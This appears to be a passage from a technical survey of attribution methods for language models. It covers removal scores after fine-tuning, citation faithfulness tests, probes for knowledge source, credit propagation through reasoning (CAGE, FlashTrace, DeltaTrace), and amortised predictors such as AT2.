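They first asked whether each method ranked the segments in the same order before and after fine-tuning. They measured this with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to agreement at the top.

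| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33, so several of these rankings were almost unrelated. The three methods that use the response's probability also tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning, as expected from the bridge example. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

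The other test was whether the scores reveal where a segment's content came from. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context but the original model did not. They converted each method's scores into labels, assuming that a relevant segment with little effect must repeat something the model already knows. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a segment counted as in-context if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, and changing the threshold did not help.

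### Is the zero a mistake?

There is a good case that the changed rankings show removal scores working properly. These scores measure the causal effect of removing a segment on the output. Fine-tuning changes that effect, so the scores should change too. Trinh and colleagues instead require a segment that supports a correct answer to score highly whether or not the model has also learned its content. A purely corroborative method would easily meet the consistency part of this requirement, because it does not depend on the model. TracLLM was usually the best at finding the segments that the original models needed, and its rankings were among the least stable, as one would expect if it tracks what a model needs.

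The labelling test has a similar problem. It uses only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without context, so deleting an in-context segment should also have little effect. Near-chance results show that removal scores can't be converted into labels for where knowledge came from, but the scores may still measure the effects of removal accurately.

Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining. A well-known fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining data, in many wordings, whereas these models made three passes over a narrow corpus using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods and settings. The original models also already knew some of the material, judging by their accuracy without context. And since the study compares only the original and fine-tuned models,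 it can't show how much fine-tuning on unrelated text would have changed the rankings.

The defence of removal scores is limited because the scores measure whether the model needed a passage, and a model can use a passage it does not need. The table shows three models that could all answer "1932" in the bridge example.

| Model | Fall in f without A and B | Answer if A and B both say 1931 |
|---|---|---|
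| Has not learned the date | 4 | 1931 |
| Has learned it but follows the text | 0 | 1931 |
| Has learned it and answers from memory | 0 | 1932 |

No deletion distinguishes the last two rows, while replacing the date does.

The case in the middle row seems to be common. Abbas and colleagues replaced dates and other numbers in retrieved passages, and also asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions with no passages. Without them, the model could produce the original value for 220 of the claims. For 191 of those (87%), it switched to the false value when the passages contained it. Deleting every passage would have suggested that the model did not need them for these 191 claims, even though changing the passages changed its answers.

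This also explains why removal scores were poor at identifying answers that came from memory in the same study. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Chance is 0.5. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite reached 0.51 on the one model tested. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. But for Qwen2.5-7B, this fell from 0.78 to 0.65 among claims the model could already produce unaided, so the signal mostly reflects what the model had already learned rather than which source it used. Precision never exceeded 45%, so most citations flagged this way would be flagged wrongly.

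Replacing a value can also cause problems. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. This inflated the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that appeared to come from memory, from 8.2% to 18.7%. The edit also creates a conflict between the document and the model's memory that the original prompt did not have. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false value but added that the source looked wrong. A model's response to this conflict may not show which source it used when the document and its memory agreed.

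### Citations chosen after the answer

Wallat and colleagues suspected that post-rationalized citations may come from simply matching words between the answer and a document. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same, and tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages, and cites them.
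2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer and append it to another document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its context.
4. If the same phrase reappears in the answer, they check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives an example. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. After the researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

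The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The often-quoted 57% therefore measures how often the model cites a plausible document after misleading text is planted in it, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, they appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model had correctly cited an article about Ledger for his role as the Joker, but after the change it cited the cartoon summary instead.

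When they planted four words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the model cited that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. This control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words, and 100% of the time without them. Wallat and colleagues avoided mistaking such citations for an effect of planting by checking citations for the same phrase.

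The gap between 57% and 14% on the same question set may be partly due to citation format. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the others. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. The models, retrieval systems and planted phrases also differed.

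Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was detectably more faithful in its citations, although the experiment could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points.

Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. In the Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in the article about him and then chosen the citation badly. Khan and Bhuyan add that the planted words are in the passage, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to use the passages. The safer conclusion is that matching words can determine which passage a model cites.

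Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into the other, to find which activations changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. In a question about the capital of Uganda, the activations at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect, apparently because they encoded that the document mentioned the same country. The activations at the answer were not among the most influential. They suggest that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer. Their analysis covers one model and short, uniform prompts, and patching locates influential components without showing how they connect.

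### Classifying the knowledge source directly

A model's internal activations might show whether it read a fact or recalled it, even if its outputs can't. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish the two. To get reliable labels, they built examples in which only one source was available. They picked a name in a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could supply it without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

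On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes scored 0.91 to 0.96 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the result but not most of it. Without retraining, a linear probe was also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other question-answering datasets, one requiring reading and the other recall.

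The probe might have learned only to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated context that did not support it. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex classifier's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. The linear probe therefore relies partly, but not entirely, on this shortcut.

Removal scores are hardest to interpret when the model knows the fact and the passage also states it. In these cases, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect stored knowledge, since the model had the fact stored in every case. The figure is close to the 87% of known claims that followed edited passages in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, but this may be a coincidence. When the two sources agree, no independent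 label shows which one the model used, so the 87.1% could reflect either the model's reliance on the passage or the probe's sensitivity to an answer in the prompt. When the prompt contradicted the model's memory, the answer itself revealed the source, and the probe's macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81.

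## Attribution in long prompts and long reasoning

A language model reads its own earlier words, so each word of an answer after the first depends on the prompt both directly and through the words before it, which the prompt also influenced. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can put thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer. An attribution method then needs a rule for handling the credit assigned to the model's own text. Long prompts cause a separate problem, because small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total score.

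### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen measured how Integrated Gradients divides credit among all earlier tokens, using OLMoE and the same 120 short questions as in the comparison of logits and probabilities. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution mass (the sum of the scores' absolute values), the question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Much of that share went to the marker at the start of the text, where models often direct spare attention even though the marker has no content.

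Nguyen then held the model's earlier tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a 0.63 correlation with the old one, and the top five overlapped by 56%. The order can change because the model's earlier tokens are now fully present along the whole path instead of being introduced gradually with the prompt.

Concluding from the 29% that the prompt hardly mattered would be the self-attribution fallacy again, as in the French translation. Nguyen also describes an analyst debugging a summary that contains an invented fact. The scores for the invented word fall mostly on the summary's preceding words and hardly at all on the source document, which can make the document seem unrelated to the error even when the model misread it. Suppose the document says that two firms discussed a merger, and the summary says "The merger was completed". The words "The merger was"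 make a word like "completed" likely in almost any text. If the analyst holds those words fixed and scores only the document, the sentence about the discussions may score highest. The original scores would lead the analyst to change how the model generates text, while the document-only scores would lead to the passage that the model misread.

Holding earlier words fixed also misses influence that passes through them. If the document led the model to write "the successful merger", and that phrase led it to write "completed", a score for "completed" alone leaves out the document's effect on the earlier phrase.

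The share of attribution that goes to generated text probably grows with the length of that text, and Nguyen's answers were short. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution mass for an answer, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. This pilot used a single example, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

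### Passing credit back through the reasoning

In an invented example, a prompt contains the sentence S, "The bridge opened in 1932", and the question Q, "How old was the bridge in 2000?" The model writes a reasoning step R, "2000 − 1932 = 68", and then the answer, "68 years". Suppose an attribution method finds these direct influences, scaled so that each column adds up to 1:

| Source | Influence on R | Influence on the answer |
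|---|---|---|
| S | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| R | – | 0.80 |

An analyst who discards R's share sees 0.05 for S and 0.15 for Q, so the question looks three times as important as the sentence with the date. Passing R's share back to its own sources reverses the order:

S: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.61

Q: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.39

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for chains of any length. Their framework, CAGE, works as follows:

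1. Use any existing attribution method to score the influence of each earlier sentence on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum. The result is a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the direct influence of sentence j on sentence i.
3. Add up the influence along paths of every length: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
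4. Read the prompt sentences' scores from the answer's row of Y. For an output of several sentences, add their rows.

A² contains the paths with one intermediate sentence, A³ those with two, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one. The paper's formula for a single token stops at one intermediate step, so longer chains need the matrix version. A prompt sentence's score is the probability that a random walk ends there, if the walk starts at the answer and repeatedly steps back to an earlier sentence chosen with the probabilities in A.

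The matrix algebra takes little compute compared with filling in A. Leave-one-out masks one sentence and reruns the model on the stored text. Each run measures that sentence's effect on all later sentences, so filling in A takes about one run per sentence of prompt and response. Gradient methods need at least one backward pass for every generated token.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with the usual practice of adding up direct scores and ignoring generated text. In one test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded the output's probability after each removal. RISE is the area under the resulting probability curve, so a lower value is better. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match those of the drops in probability. CAGE did better in all 120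 comparisons, by 11% on average on two datasets and 16% on a third, although some of the gains were tiny.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a weaker test. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured the percentage of real sentences that scored between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total. In their illustrated example, where real and irrelevant sentences alternate, a method that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect result despite giving nearly half the credit to irrelevant text.

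CAGE's normalisation can also mislead. Suppose masking S lowers R's log-probability by 7 and masking Q lowers it by 3. In a second model, which knows the opening date from training, the drops are only 0.07 and 0.03. Dividing each drop by the pair's sum gives 0.70 and 0.30 in both models, so S can score 0.61 in both even though the second model hardly needed it. Walker and Ewetz normalise because raw scores can grow without limit as they multiply along paths, and negative scores can flip sign repeatedly. In an ablation with leave-one-out on Qwen3-8B, RISE was 0.186 with both constraints and 0.214 with neither. CAGE also inherits errors from the method that fills in A, such as leave-one-out's near-zero scores for a step that the reasoning states twice.

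*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar series for models that reason about images. Its illustration shows why counting every path can matter. In a picture of an officer, the relevant patch, the officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 by direct score, 51st by the strongest single path, and second when all paths were counted.

### Scoring thousands of reasoning tokens

The direct scores take a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. A method that explains one token at a time compares about M × N pairs of vectors for M generated tokens and N context tokens. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace avoids most of this work by explaining a whole stretch of text at once.

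In an attention layer, source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is a vector that depends only on the source. The source's contribution to a stretch of text T is therefore

Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ × Σ αᵢⱼ, summing over the positions i in T.

The program computes vⱼ once and multiplies it by a sum of ordinary numbers. It then scores the source by how much smaller the summed vector for the stretch would be without that contribution. The number of slow vector operations now grows with N instead of M × N. With a 100-token prompt and 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method based on the same kind of score, took over 38 minutes.

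Summing reduces accuracy. If the vectors at two reasoning tokens point in opposite directions, they cancel, and a source that mattered to only one of them can get a score of zero. On MoreHopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, a version that treated every reasoning token separately had a better RISE than FlashTrace (0.116 compared with 0.128), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

To pass credit back, FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then explains the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by the score it has just received. If w⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the prompt's scores from pass k and ρₖ is the share that went to reasoning in that pass, the final scores are

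w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁w⁽²⁾ + …

In the bridge example, w⁽⁰⁾ is 0.05 for S and 0.15 for Q, ρ₀ is 0.80, and w⁽¹⁾ is 0.70 for S and 0.30 for Q. The result is again 0.61 for S and 0.39 for Q. The two methods differ on longer chains because FlashTrace normally stops after one extra pass. If 80% of the credit falls on reasoning in each pass, 64% is still on the reasoning after the extra pass and never reaches the prompt.

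There is little evidence that this recursion helps. In Pan and colleagues' ablation on MoreHopQA, the extra pass changed RISE from 0.127 to 0.128 and MAS from 0.209 to 0.205 (lower is better for both), though they describe it as a significant improvement. IFR scored 0.146 on RISE and 0.228 on MAS, so FlashTrace had most of its advantage over IFR on this dataset without the extra pass.

A later comparison also weakens the paper's most striking result. In variable tracking, the model follows a chain of assignments such as "X2 = X1" scattered through irrelevant text. Pan and colleagues found that the 10% of tokens FlashTrace ranked highest included 51% to 76% of the relevant ones, compared with at most 25% for any other method. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but ranked only tokens in the passage itself. With two-step chains, IFR's result rose from 14% to 81%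 and AttnLRP's from 21% to 83%, while FlashTrace reached 72%. In the original test, the older methods had probably picked out the right assignments within the passage but given even higher scores to instructions and other text outside it.

DeltaTrace avoids repeated passes by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model on the stored response twice, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then works backward through the network, dividing the change in each operation's output by the change in its input, whereas a gradient method would use the slope at the real input. For the minimum in the original bridge example, this gives the same ratio of one half as relevance propagation, so A and B again score 2 each. The scores always add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability, and negative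 scores identify text that made the response less likely.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. Its RISE score on MoreHopQA was 0.070, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace had better RISE scores when the model had to look up several separate items. The deletion test favours DeltaTrace to some extent, because both mask prompt tokens in the same way. DeltaTrace also found more of the relevant text in all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, a result that does not depend on deletion. Most of these tests used prompts of only about a thousand tokens.

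### Keeping the reasoning or writing it again

All these methods analyse reasoning that the model has already written. If an analyst deletes S from the bridge prompt but leaves "2000 − 1932 = 68" in place, the model can still read off the answer. The analyst could instead measure the probability of the reasoning and answer together, or let the model reason afresh without S. With invented numbers, the three measurements might be:

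| What the analyst measures | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer, given the stored reasoning | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Log-probability of the stored reasoning and answer | −4.1 | −11.1 |
| Share of new runs that answer "68" | 95% | 5% |

The first measurement misses the influence of S completely, because S influenced the answer through the reasoning. The second detects that influence but also counts influences on wording. Suppose the prompt also asks for a formal tone, and the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning. If deleting that request lowers each token's log-probability by 0.1, the total falls by 10, more than the 7 for S, even if the model would answer "68" just as often without the request.

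New runs measure whether the final answer depends on S, whatever route the model takes. In symbols, the probability of an answer a to a prompt x is

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text r. Stored reasoning supplies one term of this sum. Estimating the rest takes many runs, because a single new answer may differ by chance even when the prompt has not changed.

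Nguyen therefore treats rescoring the original text and regenerating it as ways to answer different questions. Someone investigating a particular transcript usually needs rescoring, since newly generated reasoning may be unrelated to the original reasoning. Regenerating is needed when deciding whether to remove a document from a system. The results can differ, since deleting a hint might change every line of the reasoning but leave the answer the same.

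The deletion tests for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace rescore the stored reasoning and answer, so a good result does not show that changing a high-scoring sentence would change the answer if the model reasoned again. Similarly, CAGE's score of 0.61 for S is a product of local scores, so no single deletion has to have an effect of that size.

### Finding one sentence in ten thousand tokens

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution in long prompts without any reasoning. They hid a sentence giving the password to an invented "zone of Hagazin" in irrelevant text, and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed each method's hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question rather than on the irrelevant text.

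The table shows hit ratios in per cent for Mistral-7B. The first row is for a method that gives every token the same score, and the last is for the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient size | 10.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
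| TDD (predictions read from internal states) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| AtMan (altered attention) | 20.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| AT2 (learned weights on attention) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3 | 27.8 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods gave more than 94% of their total score to irrelevant text. The figures were nearly the same with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The highest scores on irrelevant text often went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

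These figures are worrying for anyone who adds up scores over a passage, but the methods may still have found the password. Only 0.7% of the tokens in the longest prompts were relevant, so AT2's 5.6% means that the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. A method can rank the right sentence first and still have a low hit ratio, because the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

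Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) grew out of an experiment with three contradictory passwords. The model normally gave the first. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attention paid to the second, its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed. ABO turns this intervention into an attribution method. It adds an adjustable number αᵢ to the attention that every layer pays to token i, before the softmax, and searches for the values that minimise

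−log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards attention that makes the output y likely. In the second term, σ maps each αᵢ to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty for attending to many tokens. The final values of αᵢ are the scores.

Part of ABO's advantage in the table may come from that penalty, which raises the hit ratio by pushing most scores down. Other methods could raise theirs by setting small scores to zero. A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half the tokens deleted, ABO and AT2 were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.2%. With 95% deleted, the figures were 51.2% for ABO and 36.2% for AT2. AT2's result is far above the 0% for equal scores, so its ranking held useful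 information despite its low hit ratio.

ABO's scores show where extra attention would support the output, which may include a passage that repeats something the model already knew. When two sentences state the same fact, the penalty can lead the search to keep one and drop the other. Models are also not ordinarily trained with altered attention, so good hit ratios do not establish that the scores are valid.

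ABO has to solve a new optimisation problem for each output it explains, and Zhang and colleagues report that the results can vary from run to run. To make ABO faster and more consistent, they suggest training a model to estimate the biases directly.

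## Training a separate predictor of removal effects

ContextCite and Attention Bias Optimization start from scratch for every output they explain. Amortised attribution does most of its computation during training and leaves the explained model unchanged. Researchers remove text from many example inputs, measure the effects, and fit a predictor that can score new inputs without further removals. Whether this saves computation depends on how many outputs need explaining. If training takes 64,000 runs, it saves computation after 2,000 outputs when the alternative needs 32 runs per output, and after 250 when the alternative needs 256.

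### Learning Shapley values without computing them

The obvious way to train such a predictor is to give it inputs together with their correct scores. For Shapley values, though, computing the correct scores is the expensive step that the predictor is meant to avoid. *FastSHAP* (2021) gets around this with a known property of Shapley values: they minimise a particular weighted squared error. If φᵢ(x) is the predictor's score for source i in input x, the loss is

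L = average of [ f(S) − f(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]², where the sum runs over the sources i in S.

The average covers the training inputs and random subsets S of their sources, excluding the empty and full subsets. A subset of k sources out of n has weight proportional to 1/[C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The scores must also add up to f with all sources minus f with none, which FastSHAP ensures by shifting every score by the same amount.

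At each training step, the program runs the explained model on a random subset of an input's sources. It adds up the predictor's scores for those sources and adjusts the predictor to bring the sum closer to the value measured in that run. This training doesn't require computing any Shapley values.

In the bridge example, the six subsets that are neither empty nor full have equal weights, and scores of 2, 2, 0 minimise the loss. These scores are off by 2 for four of the six subsets, such as A alone, so the loss cannot fall below 2.67. A loss well above zero may therefore result from interactions between sources rather than a failure in training.

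### Why noisy scores can be good enough

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use a simpler loss. They compute a cheap, inaccurate estimate of each example's scores and train the predictor on those estimates by ordinary regression. Let a(x) be the correct scores, ã(x) the noisy estimate and a(x; θ) the prediction. If the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, then

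average ‖a(x; θ) − ã(x)‖² = average ‖a(x; θ) − a(x)‖² + N

where N is the variance of the estimates. The predictor has no influence on N, so minimising the error against the noisy scores also minimises the error against the correct ones.

If we estimate the Shapley values in the bridge example from one random ordering of the sentences, whichever of A and B comes first gets all the credit. The estimate is 4, 0, 0 half the time and 0, 4, 0 the other half, while the correct values are 2, 2, 0. When a predictor is trained on these estimates, outputting 2, 2, 0 gives a squared error of 8 every time. Outputting 4, 0, 0 gives an error of 0 half the time and 32 the other half, which averages 16. Minimising squared error therefore moves the predictor towards the correct values, even though no training label contains them.

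Bias in the training labels does more damage than noise. Leave-one-out has no noise, since it gives 0, 0, 0 for this example every time, but as an estimate of the Shapley values it is always wrong in the same direction. A predictor trained on it would learn 0, 0, 0 however many examples it saw. Noise only slows learning. For a linear predictor, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the labels and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps.

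Each input usually has only one noisy label, so the predictor has to average out the noise across similar inputs. This works if similar inputs have similar scores and the predictor does not memorise its labels.

Covert and colleagues tested the approach on an image classifier, dividing each image into 196 patches. Their training labels came from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by solving the weighted regression above for one input at a time. The predictor was about as accurate as KernelSHAP run on 10,000 to 40,000 subsets per image, although its training labels used about a tenth as many. For the same total computation, including training, it had a lower error than estimating each image separately on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. Labels from a biased estimator gave poor results, as expected from the theory. FastSHAP was about as accurate as this approach for the same amount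 of computation.

Covert and colleagues had more difficulty with LIME and with Banzhaf values, which average a source's effect over all subsets with equal weight, because the size of the scores varied a lot between inputs. This matters for language models because ContextCite's scores are closely related to both.

### From images to text

A predictor could save a lot of time on text too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) develops an amortised predictor for text classifiers and reports that estimating Shapley values for BERT took an average of 3.47 seconds per text, more than 150 times as long as running the classifier once. Estimation takes even longer for longer texts because reliable estimates need more removals.

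Prompts also vary in length, while a picture can always be divided into 196 patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Seq2SHAP, a predictor designed for inputs of any length. It explains vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its scores measure how much each word of the question or region of the image shifts the model's answer towards the one it would give without the image.

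Seq2SHAP is a small transformer that takes as input the internal states from a middle layer of the model being explained. It is trained on noisy KernelSHAP estimates computed in advance, because running a large model at every training step, as FastSHAP does, would take too much compute. Scoring a new input requires two runs of the model being explained and one of the predictor. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this took 0.13 seconds, which was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets.

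The evidence for Seq2SHAP's accuracy is limited. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report correlations of 0.989 and 0.991 with KernelSHAP on two datasets, but these compare only one number per question, which combines the average score of the words with that of the image regions. Part of the training loss rewards Seq2SHAP for matching this number. A predictor could get the averages right while giving credit to the wrong words.

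### Attention weights as evidence

A predictor for a language model needs information about how the model used its input, and this information must take little compute to obtain. Attention weights are an obvious candidate because the model already computes them. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes the usual way to turn them into a score, which is to average the attention weights from the output's tokens to the source's tokens. It also reports that this baseline performs poorly.

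A large attention weight does not always mean a large removal effect. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute their own attention weights. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a small vector contributes little. Later layers may also not use the head's output. Attention also helps predict the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token the model writes. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 would probably attend to text relevant to both words, although it writes only one of them. In the bridge example, a model might attend equally to A and B, even though deleting either one changes nothing.

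Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights helped predict the effect of setting an attention weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. In *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that a model's own weights can be meaningful even if other weights produce the same output.

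These experiments used small networks, many with a single attention layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the heads do different things. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match, one head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the three field goals the answer mentioned. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful signal with the rest, and in this example a seemingly arbitrary token had the highest average score.

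### One coefficient for each attention head

Attribution with Attention (AT2), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much to rely on each head. Let aₗₕ(s) be the attention that head h in layer l pays to source s, added up over the tokens of s and averaged over the tokens of the output. The attribution score is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × aₗₕ(s), summing over every layer l and head h.

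The coefficients θₗₕ are the only things AT2 learns. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Setting them all to the same value gives average attention, which is where training starts. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's own response.
2. For each example, draw 32 random subsets of the prompt's tokens, keeping each token with probability one half. Hide the others by blocking all attention to them.
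3. For each subset, measure the probability p of a sentence in the original response, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), as ContextCite does.
4. Predict the effect of each subset by adding up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remain.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured values across the example's subsets. This is 1 when the two follow a perfect rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.
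6. Adjust the coefficients to raise the average correlation. The loss is the correlation with its sign reversed.

The removals need about 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite fits a separate set of weights to each example's measurements, whereas AT2 pools all its measurements to estimate about a thousand coefficients. Pooling makes errors in individual examples more likely to average out, as they do for Covert and colleagues' noisy labels.

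The correlation loss can handle scores whose size varies between inputs, because multiplying all the scores for an example by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, AT2 does not learn from this loss how much a source changes the log-probability. An example in which removals change the log-probability by 0.01 counts as much in training as one in which they change it by 10. This is a disadvantage when the model can already answer without the sources. Deleting the sentences about the bridge's opening would then have no effect, but AT2 can still score them highly if the heads it relies on attend to them.

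### How AT2 compares with fresh removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks, using 400 examples from each dataset. In context attribution, the sources were parts of a supplied text. In thought attribution, the sources also included the reasoning the model had written before its final response.

| | Context attribution | Thought attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Explained models | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B |
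| Test datasets | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | DROP, Global Opinions QA |
| Generic training data | Dolly 15k (instructions with a context) | AGIEval (law, logic and mathematics problems) |

The baselines were average attention, the size of the gradient, and a linear surrogate fitted separately to each example as in ContextCite, with 32 to 256 runs. The measures were the top-5 drop and the LDS.

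AT2 consistently beat attention and gradients on both measures, and roughly matched the separately fitted surrogates even when those used many runs. Its advantage over plain attention mattered most for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the heads worked badly. The heads therefore contained usable information about removal effects that averaging hid. As with ContextCite, the tests resemble the training, so the fair comparison is with the surrogates, which have the same advantage but require much more computation per example.

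AT2 did about as well when trained on the generic datasets as when trained on examples of the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The coefficients do not transfer between models in any obvious way. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for the other two models were spread across all layers. Each new model therefore needs its own training run. AT2 also requires access to the model's attention weights.

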